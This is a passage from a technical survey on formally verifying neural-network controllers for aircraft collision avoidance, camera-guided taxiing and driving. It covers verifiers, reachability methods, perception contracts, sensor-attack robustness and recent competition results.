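Newer systems use language models in the car itself. The 2025 survey describes one that retrieves the traffic laws relevant to a scene, such as meeting a school bus with flashing lights, and asks a language model to interpret them for the planner. The planner then relies entirely on the model's interpretation of the law, which nobody has proved correct. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model instead proposes what the car should do, and a separate verification step uses the reachable set to check the proposal against formal traffic rules. *SanDRA* keeps the rules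 out of the prompt because a model may interpret them ambiguously. Its running example is section 4(1), written in LTL with a distance that includes the car's reaction time. An error by the language model can still make the car slow or indecisive, but it shouldn't make the car follow too closely, provided that the formula is right and the measured gap and speeds are accurate.

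## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu)

ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Unmanned Aircraft, tells a drone when to turn to avoid colliding with another aircraft. Its specification is that the two aircraft must never come within 500 feet of each other. This needs much less interpretation than a traffic rule, but proving that a neural network satisfies it is hard.

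*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes ACAS Xu as choosing one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. In the paper's model, a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

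The original controller looks up the best advisory in tables that take up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine intervals of time to loss of vertical separation. Together the networks take up about 3 MB, and they also run faster and alert the aircraft earlier. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and scores every advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

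A network trained this way only approximates its table. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), a network learned the table for a toy problem in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and it chose the right action 97.8% of the time. A safety proof for ACAS Xu has to show that such errors never combine to cause a collision.

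### Verifying a single network

The networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand:

$$a_1 = x_1 + x_2,\qquad a_2 = x_1 - x_2,\qquad y = \max(0,a_1) + \max(0,a_2)$$

Let both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let the specification require that $y$ never exceeds 2.5.

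Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, searches for a counterexample, meaning inputs in the allowed range that make $y$ larger than 2.5. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. ReLU units are not linear, so Reluplex treats each unit's sum and output as separate variables and at first does not enforce the ReLU rule that links them. Here it might start from $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ with both outputs at 1.3. That gives $y = 2.6$, but it is not a real counterexample, because a unit whose sum is 0 must output 0. Reluplex repairs these violations one by one. If a unit keeps violating the rule, Reluplex splits the problem into a case where the unit is on (its output equals its sum) and a case where it is off (its output is 0).

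Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the problem is linear and the simplex method can solve it. The example has four cases. With both units on, $y = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. With only one on, $y$ is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, again at most 2. With both off, $y$ is 0. None of the cases gives a counterexample, so the network meets the specification.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden ReLU units, each either active or inactive, which gives up to $2^{300}$ cases. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but no known method finds one or rules it out in polynomial time for every network. Practical tools depend on discarding most cases without examining them.

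Bound propagation does this by pushing ranges through the network instead of single values. In the example, both sums lie between −2 and 2, so both outputs lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the limit of 2.5, because it ignores that the units share their inputs. $a_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $a_2$ only when $x_2 = -1$, so they can't both be 2 at once.

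Linear bounds keep some of that information. For any $a$ between −2 and 2, $\max(0,a)$ is at most $a/2 + 1$, the straight line that joins the ends of the ReLU curve. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \le \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel and the bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still too high.

Branch and bound combines splitting with these quickly computed bounds. If $a_1$ is negative, the first unit is off and $y$ is at most 2, whatever the second unit does. If $a_1$ is zero or more, the linear bound for the second unit still gives only $y \le 3$, so the verifier splits that unit too and gets $y \le 2$ in both cases. The proof takes three cases instead of four. The reduction is much larger in a big network, where one good bound can rule out an enormous number of combinations at once.

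The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it computes linear bounds on graphics processors, tightens them by gradient ascent, and uses the information from each split to tighten them further. Bounding can save a lot of time. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the hill-climbing problem into 341,523 small regions and asked which actions the network could choose in each. Reluplex took almost 16 hours, while ReluVal, which propagates ranges, took 73 seconds. Testing 100 random points per region took 173 seconds and missed an action.

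### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A proof about one network covers one advisory at one moment. It can show, for instance, that the network never advises a left turn when the intruder is in a certain region on the left. But each advisory changes where the aircraft will be a second later and determines which network runs next. Clavière and colleagues doubt that engineers could write a complete specification for each network, because its intended behaviour usually exists only as a set of examples.

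Julian and Kochenderfer describe how reasonable advisories can lead to a collision. Their system, VerticalCAS, is a simplified relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below the intruder and the pilot reacts up to three seconds late. The system advises a descent, but the aircraft keeps climbing and ends up above the intruder. The system now advises a climb, while the pilot starts to follow the earlier advice to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft collide. Every advisory suited the positions at the time, so checking each one separately would not reveal the problem.

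Closed-loop reachability follows the entire sequence. Julian and Kochenderfer's method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells, and use a network verifier to list every advisory the network could give anywhere in each cell.
2. For each cell the aircraft could be in, and each advisory on its list, calculate the region the aircraft could reach one second later under every acceleration the model allows.
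3. Mark every cell that this region touches. The marked cells are the new set of possible states.
4. Repeat until the encounter is over. If the marked cells never include an unsafe state, the system is safe.

The computed set is usually larger than the true one, because step 3 marks a whole cell even if the region touches only its corner, and the next round treats the whole cell as reachable.

Errors also grow when the analysis doesn't track how an action depends on the state. Suppose a controller halves a deviation $x$ at every step by subtracting $u = x/2$. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. An analysis that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for $x = 1$ together with $u = -0.5$, so it computes a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true deviation is below 0.001, but the computed range extends to almost ±58. Smaller cells reduce this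 error but require more computation. Tools can also carry the relation between $u$ and $x$ forward as a formula.

Julian and Kochenderfer used 3.65 million cells for VerticalCAS. Checking nine possible advisories in each cell required 32.8 million Reluplex queries, which took 175 hours of processor time, or about 0.02 seconds per query. This proved that the aircraft is always more than 100 feet above or below the intruder when they pass, provided that the intruder flies level and the pilot responds at once with an acceleration within the assumed limits. The proof fails if the pilot can accelerate at up to half the strength of gravity instead of a third, or if the pilot takes three seconds to respond. Preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once restored the guarantee even with the delay.

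### What was proved about ACAS Xu

Clavière and colleagues applied reachability analysis to the ACAS Xu networks themselves. In their model, the drone flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. Both fly at the same altitude, so the analysis uses only five of the 45 networks. The encounter begins when the intruder comes within sensor range at 8,000 feet, and the analysis covers the next 20 seconds. The drone chooses a new advisory every second.

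Their method encloses all positions during each second, not just those at the end of it. The two aircraft can approach each other at up to 1,300 feet per second, and the danger zone around the drone is 1,000 feet wide, so an intruder could fly through it between two checks. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for looking only at separate instants.

The analysis divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes, each covering 80 feet of the sensor circle and 0.01 radians of intruder heading. When it couldn't prove a box safe, it split the box into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to twice. To keep the number of possible states from growing too quickly, it merged nearby sets that shared the same advisory, which saves time but makes the result less precise.

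The computation took about 12 days and proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The other 9.7% remain undecided, and the analysis didn't search for actual collisions there. Encounters were hardest when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, where only about 75% of starting states were proved safe. Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in an undecided state.

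Even the proved share depends on the strong assumptions that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the drone's speed never changes, and the networks receive the true position and heading. The last assumption fails when someone attacks the sensors.

### Small errors that never stop

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019), the attacker may add an error to the readings at every step, as long as each error stays below a fixed limit (a bounded perturbation). An analysis that follows the system for 20 seconds can't cover an attack with no end, so the method looks for an invariant set, a region the system can't leave once inside.

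A one-dimensional example shows the idea. Let the state follow $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$, starting at zero, and let the controller read $y_t = x_t + w_t$, where the attacker picks any $w_t$ between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose a network verifier has proved that $u$ stays between −0.1 and 0.1 whenever the reading is between −0.3 and 0.3. Then the state can never move further from zero than

$$0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + \dots = 0.2,$$

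and with the attacker's 0.1 added, the next reading is within 0.3 again. So the condition on the readings holds at the next step as well, and at every step after that.

The general condition has the same form:

$$\Phi_w \bar w + \Phi_u \bar u + \Phi_\delta \bar\delta \le \bar y$$

Here $\bar w$ is the limit on the attack, $\bar u$ on the network's output, $\bar\delta$ on the effect of model errors, and $\bar y$ on the readings. Each $\Phi$ measures how much the machine can amplify the corresponding influence over all time. In the example, $\Phi_w$ is 1 and $\Phi_u$ is 2, so the left side is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A similar condition keeps the model error within its own limit.

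To find a suitable $\bar y$, the algorithm starts with a very small one. It uses a network verifier to find how large the output can get, then calculates how large the readings could become as a result. If the readings could exceed $\bar y$, it enlarges $\bar y$ and tries again. It stops when the condition holds, when the state or control would exceed its permitted range, or after 200 rounds. For a machine that is unstable on its own, such as a pole balanced on a cart, the method splits the network into a linear part that stabilises the machine and a remainder, and applies the condition to the remainder.

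Wang and colleagues tested the certificate only on this cart and pole, with the attacker falsifying the measured angle. With the pole allowed to lean up to 0.7 degrees, the method certified errors of about 0.07 degrees. That was 5.3 times the error certified by a standard method based on a Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on how fast the network's output can change. The comparison favoured the standard method, because they estimated its constant from samples, which can only make it too small.

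One attack was designed to push the pole in time with its natural swing. At one attack strength, it moved the pole by 31.4 units, while a million steps of random errors moved it by at most 5.2. Testing with random errors alone would have underestimated how far an attack could move the pole by a factor of six.

The certificate also works for networks whose output jumps between fixed levels, as ACAS Xu's advisories do. But it assumes that the machine is linear apart from an error of limited size. The geometry of two turning aircraft is strongly nonlinear, so a useful certificate for ACAS Xu would need either a small region or a large allowance for model error. When Wang and colleagues learned the model from data, they estimated the size of its error by resampling, which makes that part of the guarantee only probabilistic.

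### The least noise that causes a collision

An attacker who wants to remain unnoticed needs the smallest sensor errors that still lead to a collision. A search algorithm can find these errors for controllers that choose from a short list of actions. It builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. If the network would choose the action anyway, the branch needs no change to the readings. Otherwise, a network verifier finds the smallest change that would make the network choose it, by trying larger and smaller limits on the change until the answer is accurate to 0.01% of the sensor range.

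The algorithm scores each path by its largest single error and always extends the path with the lowest score, so the first path that reaches an unsafe state has the lowest score of all such paths. If the algorithm stops early, it still guarantees that no attack smaller than its current score can succeed from the given start within the given number of steps.

For ACAS Xu, the search starts at a collision and works backwards through earlier states until it finds one where the network would advise "clear of conflict" twice in a row. With errors allowed in distance, bearing and heading, the smallest errors it found that led to a collision were 0.63% of each sensor's range, or about 2.3 degrees for the bearing. When only the bearing was wrong, a collision required an error of 4.96 degrees, and bearing was the most vulnerable of the three inputs. Most of the collisions required false readings in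 more than three quarters of the steps, and all required them in more than one. A monitor that looks for a persistent small bias therefore has some chance of catching such an attack.

The other three test systems were a wingman aircraft joining a formation, a cart balancing a pole, and a simulated lunar lander. The stated overall result is that errors below 1% of the sensor range can make these systems fail. The detailed figures don't all support this, since the smallest error given for the formation task is 7.1%.

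The search also provided a baseline for judging other attacks on the cart and pole. For a set of starting states where the smallest attack that could succeed was 1.6%, an attack trained by trial and error first succeeded at 1.65% and succeeded every time at 2.5%. Two simpler attacks needed at least 13.2% and 14.7%. Testing the controller with only the simpler attacks would have made it look about eight times as robust as it is.

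The 0.63% figure for ACAS Xu is not a safety guarantee. The search is exact for each collision state it starts from, but it can only sample the infinitely many such states, so another collision may need an even smaller error. A guarantee for all starting states would require a reachability analysis that includes the attacker when listing the possible advisories. In the analysis by Clavière and colleagues, each starting box covers about 0.6 degrees of bearing. If an attacker could shift the bearing by 2.3 degrees either way, the list would have to include every advisory the network gives over a range of about 5 degrees. The reachable sets would grow much faster, and the share proved safe would probably fall well below 90.3%. A sparse attack that falsifies a position by miles would exceed all of these limits.

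### The 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP, one of two annual competitions that show progress in verification tools, tests proofs about single networks, and its benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so a tool that guessed would do badly.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports on four tools that worked on the same 12 closed-loop benchmarks as the year before. One, CORA, settled 21 of its 23 test cases, 18 of them in under ten seconds. It proved in about three seconds that a learned cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. CORA balanced speed against precision separately for each benchmark. On the cart-and-pole benchmark, it proved the result only for a smaller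 set of starting states. The networks are small, and none of the benchmarks includes an attack on the sensors.

A spacecraft-docking controller looked stable in CORA's simulations, but CORA returned "unknown" because the set of reachable states it computed grew too large. Training that includes whole sets of inputs can make such proofs easier. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation controller trained in the usual way, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained with such sets.

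In VerticalCAS, another of the benchmarks, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it. The aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each second for the next ten seconds. CORA tested each of four rates of descent twice, once with the pilot always choosing the middle of the allowed accelerations and once with the pilot choosing the worst.

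| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Violation |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violation | Violation |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violation | Violation |

In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), CROWN-Reach and another tool, NNV, reached the same eight verdicts. No controller could pass four of the five tests that found violations, so those four don't show a defect in the network. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 28.5 feet per second, is only about 93 feet above it after two seconds, even with the strongest upward acceleration in the model. At 25.5 feet per second, it is 99.5 feet above. A violation is also not a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation. These results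 don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, which started earlier and checked the height only at the moment of passing.

Small differences in how tools model a system can reverse the verification result. In the 2025 competition, four tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into its target range in time, but a fifth, immrax, found that it fails. The four modeled the network as updating its command at fixed intervals, as the benchmark prescribes, while immrax modeled it as reacting continuously.

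### Proofs in exact arithmetic, networks in rounded arithmetic

Szász and colleagues used rounding errors to hide behaviour in a network. Ladner and colleagues describe how such errors also cause problems when nobody exploits them.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by up to a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In the two-unit network above, $y$ never exceeds 2, so the claim that $y$ stays below 2.00005 is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, someone could submit the counterexample $x_1 = 1.00003$, $x_2 = 0$, which gives $y = 2.00006$.

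Since 2026, the inputs of a counterexample must satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference run also rounds numbers, and a case very close to the limit may give a different result on another machine.

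Julian and Kochenderfer met the same problem on a small scale. In the hill-climbing example, Reluplex reported three actions as possible inside a region when the network chooses them only just outside it, and a stricter tolerance removed them. These errors were harmless because they made the reachable set slightly too large. But an error that removed an advisory the aircraft might receive would make the proof unsound. This could happen in ACAS Xu where two advisories have almost the same score, since rounding can then determine which one the network chooses. A careful analysis would treat both advisories as possible whenever their scores differ by less than the largest rounding error, which requires a proven limit on that error for the computer that flies the aircraft.

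## An aircraft that steers by camera on the taxiway

ACAS Xu receives the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading as numbers. An aircraft that steers by camera gets an image instead, and a neural network has to estimate from it where the aircraft is. The usual test case for proofs about such systems is a taxiing task known as TaxiNet. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, analysed a version in which a Cessna 208B taxis along a runway at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. A camera on the right wing films the runway. From each image, the network estimates the distance $p$ from the centreline in metres and the angle $\theta$ to it in degrees. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

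$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

An aircraft that appears to be 5 metres off the line and pointing straight ahead steers 3.7 degrees back towards it. The specification requires that $p$ never reach 10 metres on either side, which is the edge of the runway.

The formula also shows how far wrong estimates can push the aircraft off the centreline. If the position estimate is always off by $e_p$ metres and the angle estimate by $e_\theta$ degrees in the same direction, the aircraft settles where the formula gives zero, about $e_p + 0.6\,e_\theta$ metres from the centreline. Errors of 3 metres and 5 degrees leave it 6 metres off. If the sum exceeds 10 metres, the settling point is beyond the runway's edge.

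Verifying the closed loop requires knowing which estimates the network could produce in each state, and therefore which images the camera could take there. No equation gives those images, because the picture at 2 metres from the centreline depends on the sunlight, the skid marks and whether a dash of the painted line is in view. A verifier also cannot simply allow every image, because even the small greyscale images in this benchmark have 128 pixels, and almost all combinations of pixel values look nothing like a runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original colour images measured 200 by 360 pixels, and Katz and colleagues shrank them to 8 by 16 to make verification feasible.

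### A network that imitates the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and another network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers called latent variables that account for everything else in the picture. Connecting the generator to the controller forms a single network with four inputs, which ordinary bound propagation can handle.

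The team then applied the cell-by-cell method that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for VerticalCAS, with 16,384 cells and a range of steering angles for each. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position if its initial angle is reasonably small. It also reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge pointing outwards, which probably can't turn in time.

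These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. To check how well those images cover the real ones, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest generated image to each of their 10,000 training images. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. A close match also doesn't guarantee that the results carry over to the real image, because a network can give different answers for two nearly identical images. The generator produced odd images at extreme values of the latent variables, so the team excluded those values from the proof.

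The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting conditions such a proof covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead uses an image generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, each with a stated range. Its smallest model for the taxiing task has 50,000 parameters and reproduces unseen images better than the original GAN, which has 2.76 million.

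They ran their verification on a different task, in which a car with a front camera must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. When an older GAN generated the camera images, the best previous method left 38% of the 10,000 cells of starting states undecided. The new procedure decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With the new image generator and colour images, it has decided more than 80% so far.

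More accurate vision networks were harder to verify. With a network that misjudged the distance by 0.38 metres on average, 120 cells could be proved safe in about ten hours. With a larger network of a newer type, which had an average error of 0.17 metres, only 10 could. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that can be proved safe.

### Contracts that bound the estimate's error

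A perception contract avoids images altogether. It assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of estimates that the network is allowed to produce there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- Conformance: in every state and every environmental condition considered, the network's actual estimate lies in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: the closed loop meets its specification whichever estimates from $M(x)$ the controller receives.

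If correctness and conformance both hold, the real system is safe. Correctness is a mathematical question about the controller and the vehicle's motion, which a verifier can settle. The researchers use samples to test conformance, which is a claim about the camera and the network.

In an early version, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues studied a car that keeps its lane by camera, a task much like taxiing. They divided the car's positions and angles into up to 160 cells and measured the network's average bias in each from at least 300 simulated images. Then they computed how far an estimate could stray from that average without making the car's tracking error grow at the next step. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell within this limit.

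Near the centre of the lane, hardly any did. A perfectly centred car has no tracking error, so the slightest misperception makes the error grow, and the permitted deviation shrinks to zero. Such a car is in no danger, but the proof failed there because it required an improvement at every step, when it would have been enough for the car to stay near the middle. A robot that drives between rows of crops showed the same pattern.

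Li and colleagues applied contracts to an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 metres from the touchdown point. Their vision system is far too complex for network verifiers, so they estimate conformance from $n$ random samples. If a share $\hat p$ of the samples satisfies the contract, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share is at least

$$\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

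Being 99.9% sure that the true share is at most one percentage point below the measured one requires about 34,500 images. Strictly, none of these images can have been used to fit the contract. When a contract is too loose to prove a safe landing, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions until the proof works or it finds a counterexample. It identified a low sun as a condition that could make the landing unsafe.

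Contracts can also help while the vehicle is driving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the contract in reverse. Given an estimate, they compute all the true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of them were real. They tested this on cruise control in 54 simulated scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the camera and no correction, it was safe in clear weather but left its lane or hit the car ahead in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the journey by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the computed set at some point did not contain the true state, so conformance had failed. On held-out test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

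### Bounds from the geometry of the scene

When an aircraft moves sideways, the whole picture shifts in a way that can be predicted from geometry. Suppose the edge of a painted line crosses two neighbouring pixels as the aircraft moves 10 centimetres, so that one pixel darkens from 1 to 0 while the other brightens from 0 to 1. If the verifier bounds each pixel's perturbation separately, it must let both vary between 0 and 1, which includes images where both are black and allows their sum to be anything from 0 to 2. If it instead writes the pixels as $1-10s$ and $10s$, where $s$ is the sideways movement in metres, their sum is always 1.

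*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) applies this idea to scenes with several moving parts. The method splits the scene into objects, bounds every pixel of each object by linear functions of the object's movement, and combines the objects into one image. A network verifier then bounds the controller's action, and the equations of motion give the next reachable set. The result is sound, and the method does not use a trained image generator, which might leave out an image.

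They tested it on three standard control problems: a pole on a cart, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm. The colour images had up to 100 by 100 pixels, far more than in the taxiing proof. At that size, bounding the images for one step took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 for the arm. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps, then became loose.

Nobody in this group tried the method on taxiing. Runway markings should suit it because they are flat shapes of known size. But the method requires a scene that divides neatly into objects with known appearance and movement, as in a simulator. Skid marks, shadows and worn paint would each need its own description, and the proof would not cover any the engineers forgot.

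### The worst error at every moment

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, like a contract, starts from a limit on the estimation error. It then calculates how much damage the worst sequence of errors within that limit can do. Lin and colleagues' tool for this, RoVer-CoRe, treats the errors as an opponent's moves.

The method needs a safety margin $l(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failure states. For taxiing, $10-|p|$, the distance to the runway's edge, will do. The value function is the smallest margin that the opponent can force between the present time $t$ and the end of the analysis $T$:

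$$V(x,t) = \min_{e,\,d}\ \min_{\tau\in[t,T]}\ l\big(\xi(\tau)\big)$$

Here $e$ is the sequence of estimation errors, $d$ the sequence of disturbances and $\xi(\tau)$ the resulting state at time $\tau$. If $V$ is 1.5, the closest the aircraft can come to the edge is 1.5 metres. If $V$ is zero or less, some sequence of errors takes it off the runway. The value function resembles the robustness of a temporal-logic formula, except that it takes the minimum over all attacks as well as over time.

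The tool computes $V$ backwards. At the final time there is nothing left for the opponent to do, so $V(x,T)=l(x)$. A short time $\Delta$ earlier, $V$ is the smaller of the present margin and the worst value the opponent can bring about next:

$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \min_{e,\,d}\, V\big(x+\Delta\, f(x,\pi(x+e),d),\ t+\Delta\big)\Big\}$$

The function $f$ describes the vehicle's motion and $\pi$ is the controller. The error $e$ appears only inside $\pi$, so an attacker who tampers with the sensors can't move the aircraft directly, but can make the controller choose an action suited to a different state. As $\Delta$ shrinks to zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation that gives the method its name.

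A larger estimate always changes the taxiing controller's steering in the same direction, so the opponent's best move is always an error of the maximum allowed size, and the tool only has to work out its sign. The only approximation in this analysis comes from storing $V$ on a grid of states. For a neural-network controller, the tool uses a network verifier to bound the possible actions, which keeps the result sound but makes it more conservative.

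Lin and colleagues measured the vision network's errors on simulated runway images and set the limits to contain a chosen share of those errors. With limits that contain up to 99.68% of the errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. At 99.7%, the proof fails for the original controller, but the tool found other settings of the steering formula that remain safe. It also showed that if the controller reacts too strongly to the position estimate, a false reading makes the aircraft overcorrect and run off the side. If the controller reacts too strongly to the angle, it can treat the aircraft as aligned while the aircraft drifts away.

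The 99.68% is a share of images, not a probability of staying on the runway. In the benchmark, the aircraft updates its steering once a second. If errors were independent between images, at least 6% of 20-second runs would include an image outside the limits. The aircraft would probably stay on the runway in most of those runs, since one bad image moves it very little, but the proof does not cover them.

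The other case study is a lunar rover that navigates by camera at night. In the dark, its position error may grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second. Switching on the headlights resets both errors to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues analysed a planning controller and a neural network trained to imitate it, over 5 seconds of driving at 1 m/s. The analysis found more unsafe starting states for the network, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the verifier's bounds are loose. They also simulated 10,000 runs of the planner with random errors from every state on the grid, but the simulations missed many states from which the worst errors cause a collision. They then used the value function to calculate how long the rover can safely drive in the dark. With the headlights switched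 on only when necessary, the rover avoided the obstacles from starting points where it had previously crashed.

This precision is practical only for systems with few state variables. The taxiing grid has three dimensions and about a million points, and each value function took at most two seconds to compute. The rover's four-dimensional grid has 100 million points, and bounding the network on it took half an hour. The landing aircraft in Li and colleagues' study has six state variables, so a grid with 100 points per dimension would need a trillion points.

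### Guarantees with a probability

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs with simulation. Its example is an emergency braking system that uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The sensors' specifications guarantee that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. The team proves that the median is accurate in the 35% of situations where both conditions hold, and spends all its simulation time on the other 65%.

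After eight hours of testing, this method showed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when the team spent the same time testing the system as a whole. For a drone that flies along a wall in the wind, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%, which cuts the bound on the chance of failure by about half. The improvement depends on sensor specifications that the team assumed and did not test. The braking example also uses the true distance plus a little random noise in place of a real vision network's output.

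Any such probability applies to a particular mix of situations. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a small wheeled robot replaces the aircraft on a simulated taxiway. The paper uses conformal prediction, which produces sets of estimates that contain the true value with a chosen probability, but only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

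Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure whether that condition still holds. They build a model in which the chance of each perception error is a range instead of a single number, and compute an upper bound $\beta$ on the probability of failure. They then collect data in the place where the system will operate and calculate the probability that the true error rates there lie within the model's ranges. This lets them guarantee, with confidence $1-\gamma$, that the system is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$. If fog makes the camera worse than the model allows, the confidence falls, and the engineers know they can't rely on $\beta$. An attack that starts after the engineers finish collecting data would not change the confidence or $\beta$.

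### What a printed pattern can do to a distance estimate

The error limits in these studies come from ordinary images, and physical attacks can produce far larger errors. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, studied stereo cameras, which work out distance by comparing the views from two lenses. An attacker could disrupt this comparison with simple repeating patterns, making an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was to one popular commercial camera. Learned depth-estimation models had a similar weakness, and existing defences didn't stop the attack. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The team proposes a defence that looks for suspicious similarity scores when the system matches the two views.

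These distances don't transfer directly to the taxiing aircraft, because it has a single camera, but they are relevant to the braking task that Akinwande and colleagues verified. An error of 20 metres is about fifty times the average error of the vision network that was easiest to verify in that task. The car in that benchmark needs about 8 metres to stop from 40 km/h with full braking. If it had to allow for obstacles that appear 20 metres too far away, it would have to brake fully whenever an obstacle appeared to be within 28 metres, so it would hardly move in city traffic.

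Each of the four methods fails differently against such a pattern. A generator trained on ordinary scenes doesn't produce the patterned obstacle, so the proof doesn't cover it. The geometric method doesn't cover it either, unless someone has added the pattern to the scene. In the contract method, the perception system no longer conforms to its contract. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis can include the attack, because it assumes a limit in metres on the position error, and an engineer can raise that limit. But with a higher limit, the analysis may only confirm that the controller is unsafe. If an attacker can shift the aircraft's position estimate by more than 10 metres for long enough, the aircraft will leave the runway, and a tighter analysis can't prove it safe.

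Other sensors can compensate for an attacked camera, because when two of three readings are accurate, the median of the three is accurate whatever the third reading is. When ScenicProver's radar and laser specifications both apply, its proof therefore also covers a camera under attack, although Vin and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose. The proof doesn't cover such an attack in rain or behind a narrow vehicle.

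### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that advanced AI systems should come with guarantees of this kind. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the taxiing aircraft, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the camera model, and the specification is the 10-metre limit.

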